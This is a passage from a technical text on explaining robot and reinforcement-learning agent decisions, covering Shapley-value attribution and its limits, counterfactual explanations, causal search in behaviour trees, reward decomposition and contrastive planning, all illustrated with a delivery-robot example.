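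The program then computed Shapley values for the tree's prediction and passed the behaviour and its cause to a rule-based sentence generator. (An explainer could also give the tree's decision path to a language model.) In one scene a boat steered round an obstacle, and the program explained that it was "transiting with a different trajectory to avoid an obstacle". This was correct, but the obstacle had scored only −0.06, while the current objective had scored −0.28. The generator seems to have based the sentence more on the name of the predicted behaviour, obstacle avoidance, than on the scores.

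In another scene, a boat was already surveying its area, but the tree predicted that it was in transit. The program therefore explained, incorrectly, that the boat was moving towards the area to perform a survey. The scores for this explanation were exactly the same as those from an earlier scene in which the boat really was in transit, so an operator couldn't have detected the error from them. Scores from a surrogate explain the surrogate's prediction, which in this case didn't match the boat's decision.

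### From scores to a sentence

Once the explainer has scored the inputs, say −0.28 for the battery and −0.10 for the distance, an engineer still has to decide how many of them the sentence should name. Naming only one, as the pizza explainer does, keeps the sentence short but makes the explanation arbitrary when two inputs tie. In Case A, the battery and the distance both score −1/2, so the robot would cite whichever comes first in the program's list.

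A cut-off is more flexible. For example, the explainer could name inputs from the largest contribution down until they cover 80% of the total. With the average trip as baseline, the battery covers 74% of the lost margin, so the robot would mention both inputs. With yesterday's trip as baseline, the distance covers 83%, so the robot would mention only the distance. In Case B, the door covers 67% and one more input would be enough to pass the cut-off, but the battery and the distance are tied again.

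One solution is to score inputs as a group when they only matter in combination. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows mathematically that separate scores cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated inputs, while group scores can. Treating the delivery robot's battery and distance as one input gives that group and the door −1/2 each in Case B. This describes a decision with two sufficient causes much better than the separate scores of −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6, but it requires someone to know which inputs belong together.

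The explanation also has to account for each score's sign. Here, a negative score means that the input counted against continuing, so the input belongs after "because" in an explanation of why the robot returned. An input with a positive score counted in favor of continuing and belongs after "although", as in "I returned because my battery was low, although I didn't have far to go."

The sentence should also name the baseline. "I returned mainly because my battery was low" is a fair summary of the margin scores when they are measured against the average trip, but it is wrong when they are measured against yesterday's trip. A better version would be "Compared with an average trip, my low battery took 28 points off my margin and the longer distance took off 10."

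Some systems leave the wording to a language model. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley-based scores for an agent that sets pump voltages in a system of four water tanks. Users see a chart of the scores with an LLM's interpretation, so an engineer can at least check the text against the numbers.

### When changing the top input changes nothing

In Case A, restoring either the battery or the distance to its value on the average trip would have kept the robot going. In Case B, opening the door would not have changed the decision, even though the door's score of −2/3 was larger in magnitude than the −1/2 in Case A. A listener who takes "most important" to mean "change this and the decision changes" will therefore be right in Case A but wrong in Case B.

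Researchers have made the same inference about much more complicated agents. Many game-playing agents take the screen image as input. A saliency map is a heat map that shows which parts of that image most affect the agent's output. Some methods produce one by blurring or masking each region and measuring how much the output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that were based on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

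Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to support a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that were the reason, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the experimenters moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right.

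Atrey and colleagues also examined Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They found no substantial relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness in the saliency maps, although nearer enemies had appeared brighter, as one would expect of an agent that had learned to avoid them. Moving the enemies also made almost no difference to their brightness.

The displayed score was also bright on the saliency maps. Altering it made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the maps stayed much the same. Here the maps correctly identified something that affected the agent but didn't show how. Atrey and colleagues tested only one type of agent on two games. I think the evidence supports their moderate conclusion that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which someone then has to test.

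Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result. It covers every method whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats each input separately when the model is just a sum of separate effects. SHAP is such a method, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual values. Suppose someone uses an input's score to judge how the output responds to small changes in that input. If the model may be as flexible as an ordinary neural network, then

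specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting a certain behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 for both, so the theorem means that the scores are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The scores depend on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the case in question. Suppose an engineer adds a check to the delivery robot that treats any battery reading above 0.55 as a sensor fault and sends the robot back. The robot's behaviour near Case A doesn't change, and more charge still helps it to go on. But the average trip, with its battery reading of 0.60, now ends in a return. The battery's score on the decision in Case A therefore changes from −1/2 to +1/2, as if the low battery had encouraged the robot to go on.

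One exception to the theorem is a linear model, such as the margin, for which the scores do show whether raising each input raises or lowers the output. Real networks might also avoid the failures the theorem permits, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

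### Relevant inputs with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. They show that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the input with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant.

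Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, input 1 guarantees the output by itself, and input 2 is irrelevant. Yet if the baseline is the average of all four rows, input 1 scores 0 and input 2 scores 1/4. Fixing input 1 at 1 before fixing input 2 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, while fixing it afterwards lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

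*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that the problem also affects models whose output changes only gradually with their inputs, not just models whose output jumps between a few values. These examples are all constructed, so they prove that the scores can mislead but don't show how often they do so for a working robot.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a repair, which Létoffé and colleagues develop further. The repair keeps the Shapley formula but changes what v(S) measures. Now v(S) is 1 if the actual values of the inputs in S guarantee the decision, and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant input then always scores zero, and no baseline is needed. For the delivery robot, the corrected scores in Case A are 1/2 for the battery, 1/2 for the distance and 0 for the door. In Case B they are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. These happen to be the same sizes as the decision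 scores against the average trip.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from their own tool on eleven datasets, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits, so their report of essentially no correlation overstates the results. The comparison cannot show which tool is better, because their tool's corrected scores meet the standard of relevance by definition. For complex models, their tool checks its guarantees only on a sample of inputs.

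The correction also doesn't justify inferring that changing an important feature would change the agent's decision. In Case B, the door still has the highest score, and opening it still doesn't change the decision.

### Matching the baseline to the question

One defence of ordinary Shapley scores is that the baseline should come from the question, so different rankings can be correct for different questions. "Why did you return today when you went on yesterday?" did not fit the form "why A and not B?", but it is ideal for feature importance. With yesterday's trip as the baseline, the robot can answer, "Mainly because I have 30 metres further to go." If someone asks why the robot didn't go on as it usually does, the baseline should be the average trip, and the answer should mention the battery.

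A company could abuse this freedom to avoid replacing a worn-out battery. If it picked a baseline with an equally poor charge, every explanation would give the distance as the cause. Matching the baseline to the foil doesn't always work either. In the example with two inputs, someone might ask why the output was 1 rather than −1/2. The matching baseline has both inputs at 0. Input 1 then scores 1/2 and input 2 scores 1, although changing input 1 alone would have been enough.

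Another defence is to claim less for the scores. Beechey and colleagues write that Shapley values measure contributions and do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. People easily read too much into the scores, as Beechey and colleagues did in their 2023 paper. They accidentally swapped the scores of two coordinates in a taxi game, and still found an interpretation for them by looking at only some of the combinations of inputs.

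Engineers who know how the method works can keep to this modest reading, but doing so is much harder for the person in the corridor. Although "The closed door contributed most to my return" is a defensible statement about Case B, it will mislead that person just as the template did.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model to find out. For a model with ten inputs whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to the inputs matters, without false alarms. But for the delivery robot in Case B, a single run with the door open is enough to show that it would have returned anyway.

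## Counterfactual explanations that change the circumstances

Running a policy again with one input changed, as with the door in Case B, is the basic step behind counterfactual explanations. They follow the pattern

Y because X = x; had X been x*, Y* would have happened.

For Case A, the delivery robot could say, "I returned because my battery was at 32%. If it had been at 35% or more, I would have gone on." The second sentence gives a specific condition that would have changed the decision, which feature-importance scores do not provide, and anyone who can run the policy can check it.

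### Finding the nearest alternative

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. In their example, a bank refuses someone a loan because their income is £30,000, but would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without requiring the bank to reveal how its algorithm works.

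The EU's highest court seems open to counterfactual explanations. Case C-203/22 concerned a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. heise reports in *ECJ* that it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

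To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues start from the actual inputs x and a desired output y′. They look for new inputs x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their preferred distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much that input usually varies. Dividing a change in input k by MADₖ makes the change count for less if the input varies a lot.

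Suppose the deviation is 0.10 for the delivery robot's battery charge and 10 metres for its distance. In Case A, 0.03 more charge would be a change of 0.3 deviations and a trip 6 metres shorter would be a change of 0.6, so the program would mention the battery. If the deviation for distance were 30 metres, the shorter trip would be a change of only 0.2 deviations, and the program would mention distance instead. As with the baseline for Shapley values, the input the robot names depends on a reference that someone chose. But here, both answers correctly describe what would have happened.

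Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, while squared differences spread the change across inputs. With squared differences and the first pair of deviations, the robot would say that it would have continued with 34.4% of its charge and 38.8 metres to go, which is correct but much less helpful.

The formula can also produce impossible input values. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but some counterfactuals gave students a race of 0.3 or −1.0. Running the search separately for each permitted value fixed this. The corrected counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the network, while those for white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions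 from the second result, because a counterfactual that leaves an input unchanged does not show that the input was irrelevant.

### Valid, minimal, plausible, actionable, diverse

Later researchers have listed several properties that a counterfactual should have. The most basic is validity, meaning that the changed circumstances produce the foil. A program should test this by running the policy, even when the answer looks obvious. With exactly 0.35 of its charge in Case A, the delivery robot should go on, but the rounding error described earlier would make it turn back. To be safe, an engineer would use 36% in the robot's explanation.

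A minimal counterfactual changes as few inputs as possible, which keeps the sentence short. A plausible one describes circumstances that could occur. If the delivery robot had 300 metres to go, its formula would require a battery charge of 165%, so the search has to cap the charge at 100% and find a shorter trip instead.

An actionable counterfactual describes a change that a person can make. The person in the corridor can open a door but probably can't recharge the robot. Salimi and colleagues examined 131 inputs from six datasets on health, education and finance, and judged that people could directly change only nine of them. When a simpler version of their system treated every input as changeable, one participant objected to its advice that a patient reduce her age. An accident investigator, however, also needs to know about causes that nobody could have changed.

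Finally, an explanation can offer a diverse set of counterfactuals. For Case A, a charge of at least 35% or a distance of at most 34 metres would have been enough to change the decision. A technician may care about the charge and a dispatcher about the distance.

### Interventions in a causal model

Wachter and colleagues treat inputs as independent when changing them. They chose to do this because accurate causal models are hard to build and their explanations were for people checking data about themselves. In a robot's surroundings, however, changing one thing often changes another.

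A causal model consists of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, a range of possible values for each variable, and a function that computes each variable from its direct causes. The do-operation, written do(X = x), deletes the arrows into X, sets X to x and recomputes everything that depends on X.

Suppose again that the corridor is crowded late in the day, when the delivery robot's battery is low. The intervention do(corridor = quiet) does not change the time or the battery level, so the robot still returns. But do(time = morning) also raises the battery level, so the robot might go on. Intervening thus separates a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. In the log, quiet corridors coincide with full batteries, so an analyst using only the log might expect the robot to go on whenever the corridor is quiet.

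Causal models can also include parts of the robot, such as its camera, that its decision rule treats as reliable. The graph can contain one variable for the door and another for the camera's reading of it. If the camera misreads an open door as closed and the battery is full, do(reading = open) would make the robot continue, so the explainer could attribute the decision to the reading instead of the door.

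### Searching a behaviour tree

Love and colleagues' method for behaviour trees combines these ideas. While the robot works, a program records every change to a state variable, along with the result and action of every node that runs. The program can later use these snapshots to restore the situation at the time of the decision.

The program then builds a causal model of one tick. It gives each node a variable for whether the node ran and another for the status it returned, and gives action nodes a third for the action chosen. The delivery robot's tree has six nodes, two of them actions, so the model needs 14 variables, plus those for the door, battery and distance. Many of the model's arrows come from the structure of the tree. For example, "check charge" runs only if "check door open" succeeds, so an arrow goes from the door check's status to the variable for whether the charge check ran.

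An engineer has to supply the rest of the model: which state variables each leaf reads, which it can alter, which actions it can choose and how state variables affect one another. If a node both reads and alters a variable, the model keeps separate versions of the variable from before and after the change, because the graph may not contain loops. The engineer doesn't have to write out what each leaf computes, because the program can get the result by running the leaf with new inputs.

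To answer why(A, B), the program keeps only the variables that can affect the variable being explained. It then uses the do-operation to set each remaining variable to each of its other values, and records the changes that produce the foil. If no single change works, it tries all pairs, then all sets of three, up to a limit. It stops at the first size that works and returns every explanation of that size. If the model is right, each explanation is valid and changes as few variables as possible.

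The user can then ask about the reason, for example "Why was your battery at 32%?" This question has the same form as the first, and the program can answer it from earlier ticks if the model includes what drains the battery.

The number of changes to try grows quickly with the size of the set. For N variables with R alternative values each, there are

C(N, D) · Rᴰ

combinations of size D, where C(N, D) is the number of ways to choose D variables. A model with 177 variables and ten alternatives for each would have 1,770 single changes, about 1.6 million pairs and about 909 million sets of three. Stopping early is what makes the method practical, though it saves nothing when the search finds no explanation.

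### Two causes, each sufficient

In Case A, the search would succeed with single changes to the battery or the distance. Case B shows why it sometimes has to continue:

| Door | Battery | Distance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.32 | 40 m | return |
| closed | 1.00 | 40 m | return |
| closed | 0.32 | 0 m | return |
| closed | 1.00 | 0 m | return |
| open | 0.35 | 40 m | go on |
| open | 0.32 | 34 m | go on |

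No single change would have altered the decision, because it was overdetermined. The common test of whether something would have happened without a given factor therefore identifies neither the door nor the battery as a cause. A program that tried only single changes would produce no counterfactual explanation.

The search over pairs gives two answers. The door must be open in both, and either the battery must be at least 35% or the distance must be at most 34 metres.

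The explanation "I returned because the door was closed and my battery was low" sounds as if both conditions were necessary, when either was enough. The program already has evidence of this, since the robot's decision stayed the same when the program changed only one condition. A better answer would be, "The door was closed, and I didn't have enough charge for the distance. Either would have made me return."

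This answer doesn't show which check ended the computation, because a rule that tested the battery before the door would produce the same table. Counterfactuals about the inputs describe how the decision depends on them, so someone who wants to know what the program did needs the log or the tree. With the causal model of the tree, an engineer could ask separately why "check charge" did not run, and the answer would be that the door was closed.

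The same model can also lead to unhelpful explanations if the search may change any variable in it. Suppose someone asks why the node "go on" didn't run in Case B. The program can apply do(status of "check charge" = success), which makes "go on" run regardless of the state of the door and battery. This is a single change, so the search stops before it tries pairs of changes. The robot would then explain that its charge check hadn't succeeded, which leaves out the door and is little use. An engineer can avoid this by allowing changes only to the door, battery and distance. Love and colleagues also barred changes to some variables in their experiments, but for other reasons.

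### Recovering a known cause

To test the search, Love and colleagues ran a behaviour tree from a default starting state, altered one variable and ran the tree again. If the robot behaved differently, they used the search to explain its behaviour at the first point of difference. The search passed if the altered variable was among the reasons it returned.

In 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, behaviour differed 687 times, and the search found the altered variable every time. The second test simulated a robot that shows people sequences of symbols to remember. Its tree had 33 nodes, its causal model had 177 variables, and the experimenters altered the user's memory, attention, reaction speed or frustration. Behaviour differed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the search again found the altered variable every time. The search took about 0.5 seconds on average and 1.3 seconds at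 most.

These perfect scores are not very surprising, because the altered variable had changed the robot's behaviour by itself. Changing it back was bound to restore the default, and a search that tries every change to a single variable should find it. The test is a good check that the program works, but it never requires a pair of changes, so it doesn't test decisions like Case B. The causal model in the memory exercise also matched the rules of the simulation, an advantage that a robot in a real home would not have.

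The search also returned an average of ten explanations per question in the memory exercise, and once as many as 37. All of them may be valid, but 37 is too many to give a user. Love and colleagues suggest preferring likely circumstances, or variables for which any change would have made a difference. They have not tested the explanations on users.

They also gave two LLMs the memory exercise. The models received a description of the task, the tree and the causal links, the full record of the run and examples of correct explanations:

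| Model | Reasons requested | Altered variable recovered | Runs citing a nonexistent variable | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | one | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4 | several | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b | one | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b | several | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

Some of the invented variables were near misses, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the task.

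The recovery rates slightly understate the performance of a model that may give only one reason, since the search could return dozens. When asked for one reason, deepseek-r1:32b named a variable that the search also accepted 59% of the time, which is still poor given that the model had all the necessary information.

The larger limitation is the choice of models. The two models had 14 and 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single desktop computer, and today's leading models are far more capable. Each model also had to answer from one long prompt and could not run the tree. I take the result as a warning about small local models, which many robots may have to use, not as an estimate of how a current frontier model would perform. Love and colleagues expect invented reasons to persist even in better systems, but they didn't test any.

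### Coarse grids, missing links and chance

The search can try only a finite number of values, so it divides continuous quantities into steps. With steps of 10%, the first battery level that works in Case A is 40%. "If my battery had been at 40%, I would have gone on" is true, but it suggests that 36% would have been too little. The program can fix this by repeatedly halving the gap between 32% and 40% until it finds the threshold.

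A coarse grid causes worse errors when only a narrow range of values would change the decision. For example, the earlier variant of the delivery rule treats battery readings above 0.55 as a sensor fault. With steps of 0.30, the program would try 0, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The robot returns in all four cases, so the program would report that no battery level could have changed the decision, when any level from 0.35 to 0.55 would have.

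Missing causal links are harder to notice. The explanation "If I had been 34 metres from the destination, I would have gone on" is true if it means that the destination was 6 metres nearer. But someone might take it to mean that the robot should have driven 6 metres further before deciding. If the robot uses half a percent of its charge per metre, as its rule assumes, driving those 6 metres would have used 3% of the battery. Its margin would have been 0.29 − 0.17 = 0.12, as before, and it would still have returned. A model without an arrow from driving to battery level represents both situations in the same way.

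Missing links can also hide causes. In one of Love and colleagues' examples, omitting the link from an action to a variable it changes removes that action from every explanation of the variable. If the engineer doesn't know what a node reads or alters, the safe option is to connect it to everything, but this slows the search.

The method also assumes that neither the tree nor its surroundings behave randomly. In the memory exercise, Love and colleagues added noise to the simulated user's answers but kept it fixed, so that a rerun would differ only because of the change under test. A robot with a random policy could similarly log its random numbers and reuse them. Otherwise, the explanation has to give a probability instead of stating that the robot "would have gone on". If more charge raised the robot's chance of going on from 20% to 90%, the explanation should include both figures, and estimating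 them would take more than one rerun.

### Counterfactuals for neural policies

When a neural network chooses actions from images, the smallest change to the image that would alter its choice may be meaningless to a person. Wachter and colleagues note that researchers use much the same search to fool image classifiers, changing pixels so slightly that people can hardly see the difference. A useful counterfactual has to change something visible and still look like a real scene.

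Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, addressed this problem for agents that play Atari games. They trained a second network to redraw a game image from a compressed description of the image and the agent's probabilities for each action. The training removed information about the action from the compressed description, so the network had to get it from the probabilities. To explain why the agent didn't choose action a′, a program changes the agent's internal representation of the scene as little as possible until a′ becomes likely, then passes the new probabilities to the second network.

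In one generated image from Space Invaders, removing an enemy changes the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". Olson and colleagues tested whether such images could help non-experts identify a flawed agent that could not see its own ship. The flawed agent scored about as well as a normal one, and people could not spot it by watching the games alone. The generated images helped participants more than either no explanation or real game images in which the agent had acted differently.

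However, the method makes a′ likely for the internal representation without checking how the agent would respond to the finished image. Saulières shows a counterfactual image from Ms. Pac-Man, made by the same method, that is hard to learn anything from because the agent supposedly moves left although Ms. Pac-Man has vanished from the screen.

Two game positions can also look nearly identical yet be many moves apart. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose a′. They score each sequence A by

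L = αR + βF + γS.

R is the number of actions, F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take them, and S is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ on arrival. α, β and γ are their weights. F is included because a counterfactual should fit the agent's habits. If an agent always prefers the blue key, explaining what it would have done after picking up the red one is misleading. S accounts for chance, and the program estimates S by simulating each sequence ten times.

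These counterfactuals describe what the agent will do if its circumstances change. The delivery robot might say, "Once I have charged and someone has opened the door, I will go on", instead of "If the door had been open and my battery fuller, I would have gone on." The person waiting for a parcel may well find this more useful, though it answers a slightly different question. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a variant called RACCER-Rewind that changes the agent's past instead.

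Gajcin and Dusparic compared their method, RACCER, with GANterfactual-RL, which generates images, on two small grid games. RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75% and 81% of cases, often because a well-trained agent would never choose the requested action. All the counterfactuals it found were valid, because the program discards any in which the agent doesn't choose that action. GANterfactual-RL always produced a counterfactual, but the agent chose the requested action in only 58% and 46% of them.

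In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw explanations from the comparison method. They were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given goal, and didn't find the explanations significantly more trustworthy. The benefit is modest, and the comparison method was designed for images rather than grids.

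Counterfactuals can also describe what an agent believed. *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) studies a simulated robot that looks for a goal in a building it has not fully explored. For each unexplored region, a neural network estimates the chance that the region leads to the goal, and the expected costs if it does and if it doesn't. When someone asks why the robot didn't choose another region, a program adjusts the network until the robot would choose that region. The program then reports how the most important estimates changed, for example that the robot would have chosen the other region if it had rated one route as more promising and another as less promising.

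Stein tested these explanations by keeping the adjusted network for the rest of the trip. In 50 trials where the robot had performed especially badly, the adjustment corrected its behaviour 37 times when the program concentrated on the four most important estimates, and 43 times when it used all of them. This is better evidence for an explanation than its plausibility, because the change it describes came from an adjustment that did redirect the robot. But the adjustment also shifts estimates that the explanation leaves out, so a listener learns only part of what would have had to be different.

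## Counterfactual explanations that change the action

A counterfactual can also keep the circumstances the same and change what the agent did. The person in the corridor may accept that the delivery robot would have continued if its battery had been fuller, but still ask why it didn't try anyway. To answer, a program has to work out what would have happened if the robot had continued with the charge it had.

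### Running the foil in a simulator

The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the event log to restore the situation at the moment of the decision.
2. Force the agent to take the foil action.
3. Simulate what follows, many times if chance plays a part.
4. Do the same for the action the agent really took, and compare the outcomes.

Suppose an engineer scores an on-time delivery at +10, a late one at +6, and a robot that runs flat in the corridor at −100. In Case A, the program makes the robot go on and simulates 100 runs. The robot delivers on time in 88 of them. In the other 12, ramps and detours use up its margin and it runs flat. The mean score is

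(88 × 10 − 12 × 100) / 100 = −3.2.

Charging first always delivers the parcel late, for +6. The robot could therefore say, "If I had gone on, I would have delivered on time in 88 of 100 simulated runs and run out of charge in 12. Charging first makes your parcel late but avoids that risk."

The second step requires a choice about how long to force the foil. If the program forces only the next action, the robot drives to its next decision point, where the rule applies again and turns it back because the margin is 0.12. The simulation would then show a late parcel and no breakdown, as if going on made hardly any difference. The figures above hold only if the program forces the robot to go on at every decision point until it arrives or stops.

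### Breaking down the expected reward

For an agent that learns from rewards, the usual score of an action is its expected reward,

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

The agent starts in situation s, takes action a and then follows its policy π. The reward at step h is r_h, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A single total such as −3.2 doesn't show where the loss comes from. Reward decomposition keeps the different kinds of reward apart. If r_h is the sum of several components r_{h,k}, then

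Q^π(s, a) = Σ_h γʰ Σ_k E[r_{h,k}],

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Without discounting, Case A breaks down like this:

| | Go on | Charge first | Advantage of charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +8.8 | +6.0 | −2.8 |
| Running flat | −12.0 | 0 | +12.0 |
| Total | −3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 |

The last column is what Saulières calls RDX, a comparison of two actions on each type of reward. A variant, MSX, keeps only the fewest advantages needed to outweigh the disadvantages. Here one advantage is enough, so the explanation can be that the robot avoided the risk of running flat.

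Totals also hide when rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. These totals look alike, but the rewards behind them do not:

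| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. To show the reward an agent expects at each step, Towers and colleagues give its neural network one output for each of the next N steps and one more for everything after that. The agent adds these outputs to choose an action. An existing agent needs retraining because it predicts only the total, which can't be split back into steps. In three Atari games, the retrained agents performed nearly as well as the originals.

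Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the total by both component and step. Their method can also forecast events, such as the probability that the robot's battery will be flat in five minutes. The forecast has to stop after some number of steps, H. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the part of the total it leaves out is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, that is about 7.2 after 20 steps and 0.12 after 100.

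### Consequences in words and on video

Few lay users want a table of expected rewards. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen et al., 2018) presents a program that describes the expected consequences of an agent's actions in words. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right as far as the wall and then up.

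This foil is a whole course of action, so the program builds a policy from it:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

Q_t is the value the agent has learned for each action, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions the user named. The bonus fades as the simulated agent gets further from the situation in question, so the agent follows the suggestion at first and gradually goes back to its own policy. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to plain forcing because the agent can still depart from the suggestion where something else pays better in the long run. (TalkToAgent, the system for water tanks, can also build whole counterfactual policies.)

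The program then simulates the most probable course of events under each policy. Classifiers translate the simulated states into concepts such as "next to the forest", and a template lists the good and bad outcomes. A contrastive answer includes only the consequences of the agent's policy that the foil policy does not share.

In a pilot study, 82 people compared examples of such explanations and tended to prefer those that gave ample information and those that covered the agent's strategy rather than a single action. However, the grid was so simple that the best single action was usually obvious. An explanation that gives only the differences also requires the listener to keep the other policy in mind. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found that complete explanations of a policy generally worked better than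 contrastive ones of the same length or longer, and no worse than shorter ones.

Ruggeri and colleagues object that the most probable course of events may leave out much of what could happen. In Case A, the most probable result of going on is an on-time delivery, so the program would report that the robot gave up an on-time delivery for a late one. The explanation would omit the 12 runs in which the robot ran flat, which are the only reason to turn back.

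Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show the outcome of a counterfactual action in a video instead of describing it in words. Their program, COViz, makes a simulated car on a motorway take its second-best action and then follow its policy for seven more steps. The video shows this car as a red rectangle, together with the original car.

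Amitai and colleagues trained three cars that valued changing lanes, speed and the right-hand lane differently. Participants watched four scenes for each car and judged which of two behaviours it cared about more:

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
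| Videos and decomposition | 64% | 63% |

The combination was clearly the most useful, yet 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked it last, and 28 ranked the videos alone first. The videos alone had the lowest score, so users' preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing between these designs.

COViz also had the problem of forcing an action only briefly. Amitai and colleagues first tried picking scenes where the car's estimates for different actions were furthest apart. In those scenes the car had the most to gain from correcting its course, so it corrected at once and the two videos were almost identical. They switched to scenes where the two cars ended up in positions of very different value, and they suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future.

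### Making a planner include the foil

With a planner, the program can write the foil into the problem, so the agent cannot return to its old behaviour. In *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues turn the user's question into a constraint, give the constrained problem to the same planner and compare the new plan with the original. To force an action, the program adds a fact that only this action can make true and makes that fact a goal. To replace an action at a given point, it follows the original plan up to that point, carries out the foil and plans again from there.

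In one example, a robot has to visit several places, some of them connected by one-way routes. Its plan goes from place 2 to place 1 and straight back, which looks wasteful. When a user asks why, the program forbids the trip back and makes a new plan, which takes 20.81 units of time instead of the original 19.80. The user might also ask why the robot went from place 2 to place 5 instead of place 4. No route leads out of place 4, so the robot could not have reached its remaining goals.

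In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) checked whether people ask questions of this kind. Fifteen participants asked 168 questions about three plans, and 151 of the questions fitted one of seven contrastive forms. The most common form, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a given action at all.

They then put 840 randomly generated questions to a planner. For each problem, the median extra wait was under four seconds. The planner found no plan for 86 of the questions within its time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Those foils may still be possible, so an honest answer would be "I found no such plan in three minutes."

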